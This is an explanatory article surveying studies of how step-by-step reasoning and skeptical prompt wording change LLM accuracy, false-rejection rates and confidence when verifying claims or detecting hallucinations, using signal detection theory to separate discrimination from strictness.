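# Chain-of-thought and skeptical prompts in claim verification: when they improve accuracy and when they cause over-rejection

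## What a verification prompt asks for and how its errors are counted

Claim verification means judging whether a statement is true, or whether given evidence supports it. Newspaper fact-checkers do it by hand. Software companies and researchers increasingly use large language models for it, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models check other models' answers for invented facts, grade answers to exam-style questions and review computer code.

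In claim verification, the model almost always receives a claim and a prompt, which is the written instruction for checking it. Sometimes it also receives a document or table to check the claim against. It returns a verdict, such as true or false, supported or refuted, or yes or no. The prompt is the easiest part to change, and people who write prompts for this work tend to add instructions to reason step by step, look for contradictions, or be skeptical. These additions can lead a model to reject true claims along with false ones, and whether an addition has helped depends a good deal on how one counts errors.

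Some prompts give the model only a claim, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", an example from *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026). The model must judge the claim from what it learned in training, without a search engine or documents. Other prompts also supply evidence and ask the model to judge the claim against it. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave models clinical-trial reports, scientific tables and charts, each with a claim about what it showed. The model is then supposed to rely on the evidence rather than its background knowledge, but the two are hard to separate. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) describe a news item about "United" paired with a statement about the "Red Devils". Readers may not call the statement supported unless they already know that both names mean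 Manchester United.

Even for a simple claim, judging from memory and judging against the evidence can give different results. Suppose the evidence reads, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. It is 330 metres tall," and the claim is, "The Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1889, is the tallest structure in Paris." Judged from memory, the claim is true, but the evidence supports only the opening date because it gives no other structure's height.

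Some tests have a third label for this situation, usually "not enough evidence", next to "supported" and "refuted", but many have only two labels. Seo and colleagues pooled 14 public test collections under the labels "attributable" and "not attributable", merging any separate label for contradicted statements into "not attributable". That label therefore covers both a document that conflicts with the claim and one that doesn't address it. The Eiffel Tower claim would count as not attributable, and a model that accepted it would be wrong even if the claim were true.

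### One claim under four prompts

Here is the same claim, with the same two sentences of evidence, under four short prompts.

| Prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| Plain | Does the evidence support the claim? Answer yes or no. |
| Step by step | Does the evidence support the claim? Think step by step, then answer yes or no. |
| Contradictions | Does the evidence support the claim? Look for contradictions between the two, then answer yes or no. |
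| Skeptical | Does the evidence support the claim? Be skeptical, and reject the claim if in doubt. Answer yes or no. |

With the plain prompt, the model decides how much support is enough. It might accept the claim because 330 metres sounds like a record, or reject it because the text doesn't mention the record.

"Think step by step" produces a chain-of-thought, which is reasoning the model writes out before its verdict. Reasoning models don't need this request because developers train them to reason at length. The phrase changes how much the model reasons but doesn't set a standard for the verdict. A model may well write in its reasoning that the evidence mentions no other building, but the prompt doesn't specify whether that is a reason to reject the claim.

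The contradictions prompt changes what the model searches for. Nothing in the evidence contradicts "tallest structure in Paris", so a model that follows the instruction literally and rejects only what the evidence contradicts will answer yes. But asking for contradictions also suggests that some exist, so a model may count the difference between "opened" and "completed" as one.

Only the skeptical prompt contains an explicit instruction about strictness. It raises the decision threshold, the amount of support a model needs before it accepts a claim, so the likely answer becomes no. Such a prompt can be a single added sentence, like the one Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*: "Be conservative in accepting the candidate answer as correct."

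Prompts used in practice often combine several of these elements, which makes it hard to tell what effect each one has. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by giving models the same programming task and code under three prompts that differ only in the output they request. The first asks for only a yes or no, the second for a verdict with an explanation, and the third for a verdict followed, if it is no, by an explanation and corrected code.

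### False rejection and false acceptance

A verifier's errors are either false rejections, where it judges a true claim or correct work to be wrong, or false acceptances, where it accepts a false claim or faulty work. Over-rejection is a false rejection rate that is high, or clearly higher than the same model's rate under a plain prompt.

"False positive" and "false negative" switch meaning from paper to paper, depending on what the researchers set out to detect. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) study hallucination detection, so "positive" means "hallucinated", and a false positive occurs when the detector flags an answer that was faithful to its source. In Jin and Chen's code reviews, "positive" means that the code meets the requirement, so correct code that the model rejects is a false negative. Both errors are false rejections. Liu and colleagues use both conventions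 in one paper. In their main plot, a false positive is a bad claim accepted, but in an appendix on models that check their own solutions, it is a good solution rejected.

Both counts depend on correct labels. Seo and colleagues used models to flag suspicious items among 1,749 and people to judge them. They found that 117 were mislabelled and 159 were too ambiguous to score, together about 16% of the total. Most of the corrections changed a label to attributable. Even with the ambiguous items removed, the number of attributable statements rose from 872 to 897, while the number of other statements fell from 869 to 693. When a model had accepted a statement that was later relabelled as attributable, its correct answer had been counted as a false acceptance.

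### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

In a hypothetical test, a model judges each of 100 true and 100 false claims twice, once under a plain prompt and once under a strict one.

| | Plain prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 85 | 65 |
| False claims accepted | 20 | 7 |
| False rejections | 15 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 82.5% | 79% |

The strict prompt removes 13 false acceptances but adds 20 false rejections. These changes mostly cancel out in accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, which falls by only 3.5 points. Accuracy alone therefore hides a large change in the model's behaviour.

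Total accuracy also depends on the mix of claims. With 20 true claims, 180 false ones and the same acceptance rates, the plain prompt would score 80.5% and the strict prompt 90.2%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on true claims and the accuracy on false claims, doesn't depend on the mix, and is 82.5% for the plain prompt and 79% for the strict one. But it still combines two error rates that move in opposite directions when strictness changes.

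Cai and colleagues had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, with and without a plausible explanation attached to the answer. With the explanations, the share of wrong answers that the models rejected fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. Average accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to around 56.5%, because the models also rejected fewer right answers. One model, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate even though it rejected fewer of the wrong answers.

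The usual way to separate the two is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Suppose the model scores its support for each claim and accepts claims that score above a threshold. At a very high threshold, it accepts nothing. As the threshold falls, it accepts more true claims and, eventually, more false ones. The ROC curve plots the share of true claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted at each threshold. For a model that guesses, the curve is a diagonal line. The better the model separates true claims from false ones, the closer the curve gets to the top left corner, where the model would accept every true claim and no false ones. The area under the curve summarizes this as the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets more support than a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

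In the invented test, the plain prompt gives a point at (20%, 85%) on such a plot, and the strict prompt gives one at (7%, 65%). These points may lie on the same curve or on two different curves.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, uses two measures. The first, d′ ("d-prime"), measures discrimination, or how well the judge separates true claims from false ones. The second, c, measures the threshold, which the theory calls the criterion. Both use the function z, which turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve. For example, z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1 and z of 16% is about −1.

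d′ = z(true accepted) − z(false accepted)

c = −[z(true accepted) + z(false accepted)] / 2

For the plain prompt, the two z values are 1.04 and −0.84, so d′ is about 1.9 and c is about −0.1. For the strict prompt, they are 0.39 and −1.48, so d′ is again about 1.9 but c is about 0.55. The model separates true claims from false ones about as well under both prompts, and only its strictness changes. Both points lie on one ROC curve, with an area under it of roughly 0.91.

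The fall in accuracy is now easy to explain. With equal numbers of true and false claims, accuracy peaks where c is 0, and the plain prompt was nearly there already. Had it been a lenient prompt that accepted 95 true claims and 41 false ones, accuracy would have started at 77%. A stricter prompt that brought the model to 85 and 20 would then have raised accuracy by 5.5 points, and d′ would still have been 1.9. So a rise in accuracy does not prove better discrimination either. A real improvement would look like 85 true claims accepted and only 7 false ones, which gives a d′ of 2.5. (Whether a stricter threshold is worth having is a separate matter, which depends on what each error costs and how common false claims are.)

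Cai and colleagues' "be conservative" sentence had an effect much like the one in the invented example. When judging answers that came with persuasive explanations, the model Gemma 3-12B rejected 25.8% of the wrong answers and 9.8% of the right ones. With the sentence added, it rejected 48.5% of the wrong answers and 24.8% of the right ones. The formulas give a d′ of 0.64 in both cases. The same sentence raised the smaller Gemma 3-4B's d′ from 0.16 to 0.32, which is still not far from guessing.

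The two measures also help identify which remedy a model needs. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes a pilot in which four commercial models judged whether German chat messages came from a person or from an AI. No model labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI under any of five prompts. Judged on these yes-or-no verdicts alone, all four seem unable to do the task. But the confidence ratings of Claude Opus 4.6 ranked the messages fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt, so that model needed a lower threshold for saying "AI". For GPT-5.4-mini the area was between 0.20 and 0.34, which means that it tended to rate human messages as more likely to be AI than the actual AI messages. Moving the threshold cannot correct that ranking.

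The meaning of c's sign depends on which outcome a paper counts as a "hit". In the formula above, as in Cai and colleagues' paper, a higher c means a stricter judge. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that oversee other models' work, counts a correctly rejected error as the hit, so a more negative c there means the judge rejects more readily.

A more serious problem is that d′ assumes the support for true claims and the support for false claims follow bell curves of equal width. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, checked the equivalent assumption for three small models answering factual questions, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the measure of support. The assumption failed in all 42 conditions. Equal widths would give a straight line with a slope of 1 on a plot of z values, but most of the slopes were between about 0.5 and 0.85. If the slope were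 0.6 in the invented test, changing only the threshold so that accepted false claims fell from 20 to 7 would leave about 74 true claims accepted and raise d′ from 1.9 to 2.1, with no gain in discrimination. Small differences in d′ between two prompts are therefore weak evidence that one discriminates better. A whole ROC curve, drawn from graded confidence ratings, is safer when available.

Skepticism can improve discrimination between true and false claims, not just make a judge stricter. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), people who read a full briefing on the strategies behind misinformation became more doubtful of false claims but not of true ones. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), Kanaan, Lee and colleagues tested warnings on language models that had to rate genuine and false notices and then act on them. The warnings improved how well the ratings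 separated the two kinds. But when the models acted, a simple forewarning cut one model's harmful actions on false notices from 29% to 7% and its correct actions on genuine ones from 89% to 48%. So an instruction to doubt can improve discrimination, move the threshold, or do some of both, and its wording does not reveal which. The same question applies to every instruction that people add to a verification prompt.

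## Whether step-by-step reasoning makes fact-checking more accurate

In tests that compare the same model with and without chain-of-thought, fact-checking accuracy usually changes by only a few points, up or down. Many fact-checking prompts ask for chain-of-thought because it helps models with mathematics and code. The gains are larger on claims that need arithmetic or a careful comparison of figures. When the model lacks the evidence to settle a claim, reasoning helps little and can make the verdict worse.

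### The early record, 2023 and 2024

The first results were discouraging. Zhang and Gao (2023), in *Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims*, gave GPT-3.5 news claims to judge from memory, along with four worked examples. In one version the examples went straight to the verdict, and in the other each included a chain-of-thought. The claims came from RAWFC, which has three labels based on the fact-checking site Snopes, and LIAR, which has six labels from its rival PolitiFact. With reasoning, the model's macro F1 fell from 48.5 to 44.4 on RAWFC and from 27.0 to 23.7 on LIAR. (The F1 score for a label combines two shares: how often the model is right when it uses the label, and how many of the claims that deserve the label receive it. Macro F1 averages this over all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.)

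Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, tested three stronger models and gave them the evidence for each claim. They took 500 claims from each of three collections. VitaminC pairs a claim with about one sentence from Wikipedia. CLIMATE-FEVER pairs claims about the climate with around eight Wikipedia sentences, and PHEMEPlus pairs social media rumours with a similar amount of text from news articles. The table gives macro F1 when the models gave only a verdict, then when they wrote out their reasoning first, both without worked examples.

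| Model | VitaminC | CLIMATE-FEVER | PHEMEPlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.85 → 0.89 | 0.80 → 0.74 | 0.73 → 0.74 |
| GPT-4 | 0.86 → 0.88 | 0.87 → 0.78 | 0.69 → 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 → 0.89 | 0.84 → 0.79 | 0.72 → 0.74 |

Reasoning slightly improved performance on VitaminC but clearly reduced it on CLIMATE-FEVER. The drop on CLIMATE-FEVER was larger when the prompt included worked examples, with GPT-4o's score falling from 0.92 to 0.78. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues describe reasoning as harmful on PHEMEPlus as well, but most of their F1 scores there rose slightly. Only Claude with worked examples got worse, falling from 0.76 to 0.73.

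In *Multilingual Fact-Checking using LLMs*, Singhal, Law and colleagues (2024) gave five models no evidence and asked them about 500 claims, half of them true, in each of five languages (Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish and Tamil). Their accuracy score counted inconclusive answers as failures. The last column below excludes them and is calculated from the paper's figures for each language. Each cell gives the result for the plain prompt first and the step-by-step prompt second.

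| Model | Accuracy, all claims | Inconclusive, per 500 claims | Accuracy, decided claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% → 41% | 74 → 146 | 59% → 57% |
| Llama 3 70B | 54% → 47% | 48 → 93 | 59% → 58% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49% → 42% | 60 → 101 | 56% → 52% |
| GPT-4o | 55% → 57% | 47 → 30 | 60% → 61% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 47% → 50% | 114 → 67 | 61% → 58% |

Across all claims, including those left undecided, chain-of-thought seems to hurt three models badly and help the other two. Most of that difference comes from how often the models left claims undecided. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell nine points overall but only about two points on the claims it decided. Claude 3 Haiku gained three points overall because it decided more claims, although it was right less often on those it decided. A newsroom that passes undecided claims to a person would lose little accuracy with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its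 staff would have more claims to check.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later tests of standard models are more favourable to chain-of-thought. In *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 16 of them on Chinese news claims with and without it. On claims published after each model's training data ended, chain-of-thought raised accuracy for 13 of the 16, and the average rose from 68.1% to 70.5%. (The paper gives an average of 70.9% with chain-of-thought, but that includes three reasoning models that were not tested with a plain prompt.) Training a model to reason brought no clear advantage over prompting a standard model to do so. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 73.4%, while DeepSeek-V3, the standard model from the same company, scored 72.2% with a plain prompt and 76.4% with chain-of-thought.

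*Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (Fontana, Corso and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 prompts for Llama 3 and Mixtral models and found no style that was best for all of them. But every prompt, including those labelled "zero-shot", asked for an explanation before the score, so the study can't show whether reasoning improves accuracy. In a separate test with neutral prompts, all the models had lower F1 scores on true claims than on false ones, partly because only 30 of the 500 claims from 2024 were true and F1 tends to be lower for a rare label.

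In a bachelor's thesis from Delft, *Explainable Fact-Checking with Large Language Models*, Serafeimidi (2025) identified seven established prompt styles and tested six of them, plus two new ones, on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The chain-of-thought prompt says "Let's think step by step" but then asks for the label before the explanation. A model that follows this format writes its reasoning after the verdict, so the written reasoning can't change the verdict.

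Some of the other prompts in the thesis did put steps before the verdict, and their results varied widely. One had the model break the claim into questions, answer them from the evidence, and then judge the claim in a second call. On 350 claims about numbers, both models were least accurate with this prompt, at 54.9% for GPT-4o-mini and 49.7% for Llama. Another had the model first choose one of seven relations between evidence and claim, ranging from definite support to definite contradiction, with an option for no relation. GPT-4o-mini was most accurate with that prompt, at 69.4%. The type of intermediate step seems to matter more than whether the prompt includes one.

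Very small models may need training before reasoning helps them. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) used a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to check claims against documents. A chain-of-thought prompt lowered its balanced accuracy from 55.7% to 51.4%, close to guessing. They then trained two copies on the same 24,100 examples. The copy trained to give only a verdict reached 57.5%, while the copy trained to write a short rationale first reached 78.1%, above the 75.9% that GPT-4o scored without special training. However, the rationales came from GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers kept only those that ended in the correct verdict, so the second copy learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, which the first never saw.

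Some recent models let users switch reasoning on and off, which makes the comparison much cleaner. Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, did this with three models on claims about numbers, with evidence supplied. The full set had 260 true claims and 604 false ones. Both error rates are available:

| Model | False rejections, thinking off → on | False acceptances, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
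| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 18.3% → 12.6% | 2.9% → 4.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 15.7% → 14.0% | 3.9% → 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% → 28.5% | 6.8% → 8.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is a clear case of over-rejection. With thinking on, it wrongly rejected 29 more of the 260 true claims. It also accepted slightly more false ones, so it became worse at telling true claims from false ones (d′ fell from about 2.4 to 2.0) rather than just stricter.

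Aarnes and Setty write that the thinking versions did "consistently" slightly worse on true claims, but under this prompt only Gemini did. DeepSeek-R1's improvement is doubtful because 6.8% of its outputs with thinking were invalid, and counting those as errors would cancel the gain. When the prompt included two worked examples, thinking raised DeepSeek-R1's false rejections from 10.3% to 13.7% but lowered Qwen3's from 20.2% to 16.5%. The effect of thinking therefore depends on the model and on the rest of the prompt.

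### Why the results differ

Aarnes and Setty's altered claims show one kind of work that reasoning does well. They replaced exact figures in true claims with ranges that contained them, such as "between 20 and 30 percent" for "25 percent", which left the claims true. Qwen3 accepted 62% of these without thinking and 78% with it, and Gemini went from 44% to 62%. They also made true claims false by raising a number by 10% and writing it out in words. Qwen3 rejected 59% of these without thinking and 78% with it. Because Qwen3 improved on both true and false claims, thinking must have improved its discrimination here. (Gemini gained nothing on the false ones, but it was already rejecting 84% of them.)

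Chegini and colleagues found a similar pattern in hallucination detection. Average accuracy was usually higher with thinking on, but the results varied between datasets. With thinking on, one model's accuracy rose from 60% to 75% on DROP, a set of reading questions that need counting and arithmetic, and from 61% to 79% on questions about company finances, but fell from 86% to 82% on questions about medical research.

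Another difference is how directly the evidence bears on the claim. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues had annotators sort claims by the kind of inference they need. In deduction, the evidence proves or disproves the claim. For example, a claim that 148 people were aboard a crashed plane is wrong if the evidence shows there were 150. In abduction, or inference to the best explanation, the evidence is partial and the reader picks the most plausible conclusion. One of their examples is a claim that recent climate change on Pluto is probably seasonal. The evidence describes only Neptune's long seasons, but the annotators counted it as support because Pluto is near Neptune and probably similar.

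Writing out the reasoning made GPT-4 much worse at claims like the Pluto one. On the 102 such claims in CLIMATE-FEVER, its errors rose from 21 to 48. Only 14 of the 102 were labeled "refuted", so at least 34 of the 48 errors were failures to accept a supported claim, compared with at most 21 without written reasoning. A likely reason is that spelling out what the evidence covers makes it explicit that Pluto is never mentioned, and the model then rejects the claim because of that gap. Rejecting the Pluto claim is correct, however, if the verifier is supposed to require evidence for every part of a claim.

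But this explains only part of the loss on CLIMATE-FEVER, because GPT-4 also made 25 more errors on the 398 claims that annotators classed as deductive. On PHEMEPlus, its extra errors on indirect evidence came to just five claims out of 36, too few to conclude much from.

Some of the labels are questionable too. All three models accepted a VitaminC claim that Peking University is in a unitary sovereign state in East Asia, based on evidence that it is a Chinese university in Beijing. The models seem to have been right, since China is such a state, but Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues count this as an error caused by ignoring part of the claim.

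When a claim is missing a fact, a model may fill it in. Aarnes and Setty tested this by replacing the numbers in true claims with "#" signs and counting the altered claims as false, since nobody could verify them. Models mostly took the number from the evidence and accepted the claim. Thinking made this more common, lowering the rejection rate from 26% to 17% for Gemini and from 23% to 11% for DeepSeek-R1. A strict checker should reject these claims, although filling in the number could be seen as a sensible way to read a damaged sentence.

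Better evidence often improves accuracy more than extra reasoning does. Zhang and Gao designed a longer prompt that has the model split a claim into parts, ask questions about each part, and search the web whenever its output indicates low confidence in an answer. This prompt scored about 54 on RAWFC but only 49.8 without the web search, barely above the plain prompt's 48.5. The form of the evidence also matters. Fontana and colleagues' models did better with a summary of the search results than with full web pages or short snippets.

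The largest test on political claims also found that reasoning helped little. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 15 models on PolitiFact claims, using 6,137 of the claims to compare standard models with reasoning models and with models that could search the web. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Standard models had a macro F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3, and reasoning models did little better. Web search gave only moderate gains, even though PolitiFact's own articles were online. Given summaries of those articles, GPT-4o reached a macro F1 of 0.90.

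That last number is less impressive than it looks because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the model only had to recognize the right summary and copy its label. The web search result better shows how much evidence helps in practice. The comparison with reasoning models is also less controlled than switching thinking on and off in one model, because it compared models, such as OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, that differ in other ways.

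Recent events are a special case of missing evidence, because a model can't work out by reasoning alone what happened after its training data ended. In Guo and colleagues' test, the 16 standard models averaged 74.4% with a plain prompt on claims from before that point and 68.1% on later ones. Chain-of-thought raised these figures to 75.8% and 70.5%, so it helped slightly more on the later claims but left most of the gap.

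### How a chain goes wrong

In an example from Zhang and Gao, chain-of-thought reasoning led GPT-3.5 to a wrong verdict on the claim that Donald Trump "has said he loves war, 'including with nukes.'" Human fact-checkers rated the claim half-true. In a speech in Iowa in November 2015, Trump said, "I love war in a certain way. But only when we win." The remark about nuclear weapons came from a separate interview, in which he suggested that Japan might be better off having them to defend itself against North Korea and was not talking about the United States using them.

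GPT-3.5 reasoned in a single sentence that Trump, during his term as the 45th president, gave speeches proclaiming his love for war. It then classified the claim as true.

That sentence contains two errors. The model invented the speeches; the real remark was a qualified aside, made more than a year before Trump took office. It also left out the nuclear weapons, the misleading part of the claim. A language model generates each word from the words before it, so the invented speeches served as evidence for the label. Nothing in the text prompted the model to check the rest, and the result was a false acceptance. Zhang and Gao's longer prompt led the same model to treat war and nuclear war as separate claims, look up the Japan interview, and answer "half-true".

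In a sample of 40 errors on RAWFC, Zhang and Gao found invented facts in 43% of the chain-of-thought cases and omissions in 60%. With their longer prompt, the figures were 5% and 13%.

Guo and colleagues found that later models also invented facts. One model accepted a rumour that a butcher in Jilin province had killed 12 people over a land dispute, citing a police report and saying that the local government had confirmed the number of victims. Police had found that no such case occurred. The researchers checked 22,000 explanations from 11 models and judged 4,891 of them flawed. Invented facts were the most common flaw, at 35%. Of the flawed explanations, 4,463 accompanied a wrong verdict and 428 a right one.

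This fits the idea that an early error carries through to the verdict, but doesn't prove it, because a model could also lean towards a verdict first and then produce reasons for it. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) provides better evidence by comparing Qwen3 models' answers to the same trivia questions with thinking on and off. Thinking corrected some wrong answers but overturned others that the models had got right when answering directly. In the traces of those reversals, the model often had the correct fact available but moved away from it. Answering trivia is a different task from judging claims, but a model that checks claims from memory relies on the same kind of recall.

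Long reasoning is another sign that a verdict may be wrong. In Aarnes and Setty's test, Qwen3's reasoning averaged about 876 tokens (words or pieces of words) when its verdict was wrong and 397 when it was right. Rao and colleagues found that their trained model tended towards false acceptances when its rationales were very short and false rejections when they were very long. Neither result shows that length causes errors because, as Rao and colleagues point out, harder claims tend to produce longer reasoning.

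Aarnes and Setty blame "overthinking" for some of the errors, but one of their examples is unconvincing. The claim was that young people had taken up more than 1 million of the more than 2 million work opportunities created, and the evidence gave 1.1 million out of 2.5 million. They write that the model should have rejected the claim directly, although the figures as printed support it.

### Whether newer models repeat the older findings

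Almost all of the early evidence comes from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and the Claude 3 models, which developers have since replaced. Zhang and Gao found losses with GPT-3.5, as did Singhal and colleagues, but these have not turned out to be general. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo gained three points from chain-of-thought in Guo and colleagues' test, so the data and the prompt must account for some of the earlier losses. The finding about indirect evidence is less secure because it comes from only three models, all now obsolete.

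Reasoning models still invented facts. Guo and colleagues examined explanations from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, a Qwen reasoning model, and found that invented facts accounted for more than 40% of the flaws when the events occurred after the models' training data ended.

Over-rejection also appears to persist. In Aarnes and Setty's test, GPT-5 and o3 rejected about 24% of the true claims, compared with 20% for GPT-4o, and they also accepted slightly more of the false ones. This comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning because the models differ in many other ways and the researchers did not run GPT-5 or o3 with thinking off.

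None of these fact-checking tests covers the leading models of late 2026, so the size of the effect in those models is uncertain. An experiment on a related task suggests that a basic weakness can remain even when models use reasoning. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku and a Qwen model weighed sources, some of which contained impossible statistics. On the study's index, those sources scored within 0.03 of sources with valid statistics for every model, whether thinking was on or off.

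## How reasoning changes a model's confidence in its verdict

Reasoning can change a model's confidence a lot even when it barely changes its accuracy. After a chain-of-thought, models tend to put nearly all their probability on one verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. These confident mistakes are hard to filter out, which matters most to users who can tolerate few false alarms.

### Reading a score from the verdict

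A language model chooses each token by giving every candidate a probability. At the point where the verdict comes, it might give "yes" 0.60 and "no" 0.30, and spread the other 0.10 over words that aren't verdicts. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the usual formula for turning these into a score:

score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

Each P is the summed probability of the different spellings of a verdict, such as "yes" and "Yes". Here the score is 0.60 / 0.90, or about 0.67. A "yes" alone doesn't show whether the score was 0.67 or 0.99.

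Suppose a company checks 1,000 chatbot answers a day, of which 950 are faithful to their sources. If the checker wrongly rejects 10% of the faithful answers, the company has to redo 95 good answers a day. At 1%, it redoes about 10. The company can't adjust this rate for a given prompt if the checker gives only yes-or-no verdicts. If the checker instead scores how well the source supports each answer, the company can lower the cut-off until it rejects only 1% of faithful answers. It then needs to know how many of the 50 unfaithful answers it still catches.

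Many users can't get these probabilities. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, Anthropic didn't provide them for any Claude model, and OpenAI withheld them for its reasoning models whenever reasoning was on. One reason for withholding them, according to *Jagged Judges* (2026), is that outsiders can use them to help copy a model.

### What a model catches at a 1% false-alarm rate

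Chegini and colleagues measured how reasoning affected such scores in hallucination detection and safety classification, using three kinds of model. Standard Llama and Qwen2.5 models reasoned only when the prompt asked them to. The researchers switched reasoning off in reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) by inserting an empty thinking section. The third kind had extra training for the task and included a Llama 8B safety classifier and two sizes of Lynx, a hallucination detector built on Llama.

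To get a score without reasoning, the researchers supplied the start of the model's answer, up to the label, and read the probabilities of the two labels. To get a score with reasoning, they let the model finish its chain of thought and then did the same.

Forcing a verdict like this can produce a misleading score. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studied judges that pick the better of two responses. Three Qwen3 judges did not begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On those pairs, a score read from the first token mostly reflected which response came first. Chegini and colleagues' method is probably less prone to this problem, because the two labels had almost all the probability at the point where the method read it.

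The hallucination task is the closer of the two to fact-checking. The model must decide whether a passage supports everything in an answer, so a false alarm means rejecting a supported answer. The table shows results for six of the ten models, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucinations caught at 1% false rejections | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 67.2% → 73.1% | 29.0% → 20.9% | 44.1% → 43.9% |
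| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.7% → 83.8% | 51.0% → 32.6% | 64.1% → 65.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 81.4% → 85.8% | 51.8% → 39.2% | 65.6% → 69.1% |
| K2-Think | 83.1% → 85.7% | 54.4% → 53.3% | 69.6% → 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 81.4% → 85.0% | 51.3% → 35.0% | 65.9% → 66.0% |
| Lynx 8B | 71.9% → 83.0% | 46.5% → 35.4% | 59.0% → 60.5% |

Reasoning made nine of the ten models more accurate, but all ten caught fewer hallucinations at the 1% limit. At the 5% limit, most of this loss disappeared. Neither accuracy nor the area under the ROC curve shows the loss. For QwQ-32B, the area rose from 0.889 to 0.921 because reasoning raised most of the curve and lowered it only at the strictest limits.

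These averages depend heavily on the HaluEval dataset, which supplies about two-thirds of the examples. If all six datasets counted equally, QwQ-32B would catch 29.7% without reasoning and 28.8% with it, and DeepSeek-R1 would catch about 30% either way. Lynx 8B would still fall from 32.5% to 22.7%. So the loss is less general than it appears from the averages, at least for reasoning models.

The effect of reasoning varied by dataset. With wrong rejections of faithful answers limited to 1%, reasoning lowered the share of unfaithful answers QwQ-32B caught from 54.0% to 23.6% on PubMedQA (medical research questions), but raised it from 26.6% to 70.6% on CovidQA (COVID-19 questions). Chegini and colleagues point out that on CovidQA the model wrongly rejected only 2.4% of faithful answers to begin with, so the cut-off hardly had to move to meet the limit. On PubMedQA it wrongly rejected 27.6%.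 Each dataset has only about 500 faithful answers, so the limit allows about five wrong rejections, and a few confident mistakes can decide the result.

Higher accuracy may not help a user who sets a strict limit. On DROP, whose reading questions need arithmetic, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 54.7% to 80.4%. But at the 1% limit, the model caught 7.0% of hallucinations without reasoning and 6.4% with it.

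The losses were larger in safety classification, where the model labels a user's request or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe, and a false alarm is a safe text labelled unsafe. With false alarms limited to 1%, the specially trained Llama 8B caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it, though its accuracy rose from 76.9% to 80.6%. QwQ-32B fell from 31.7% to 8.1%. At the 5% limit, the trained Llama still fell from 62.6% to 46.0%. Reasoning also improved accuracy less reliably than in hallucination detection. It lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 from 81.9% to 80.2%, and that of Llama 8B without the special training from 80.0% to 77.7%. The hallucination figures are the better guide for claim verification, because deciding whether a text is unsafe is quite unlike comparing an answer with a passage.

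### How scores move towards 0 and 1

Chegini and colleagues trace the loss to polarized confidence, meaning scores that cluster near 0 and 1. Without reasoning, the trained safety classifier gave many texts scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and its mistakes were often in that range. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those of texts it got wrong.

An invented example shows why this is a problem. A detector scores 1,000 faithful answers, with a high score meaning "hallucinated". Without reasoning, 80 of them score above 0.5 but only 10 score above 0.8. A cut-off of 0.8 therefore meets the 1% limit on faithful answers wrongly flagged, and it catches the hallucinated answers that score above 0.8. With reasoning, only 50 faithful answers score above 0.5, which is better for accuracy, but 40 of those score above 0.99, as do most of the hallucinated answers. A cut-off high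 enough to meet the 1% limit would then miss most of the hallucinated answers.

The researchers stopped the reasoning after each token and read the score to see when the confidence appeared. In one case, Llama 8B initially gave a safe user request a 9% chance of being unsafe, and this climbed to 99% as the reasoning continued. The average score for false alarms rose in the same way in both tasks.

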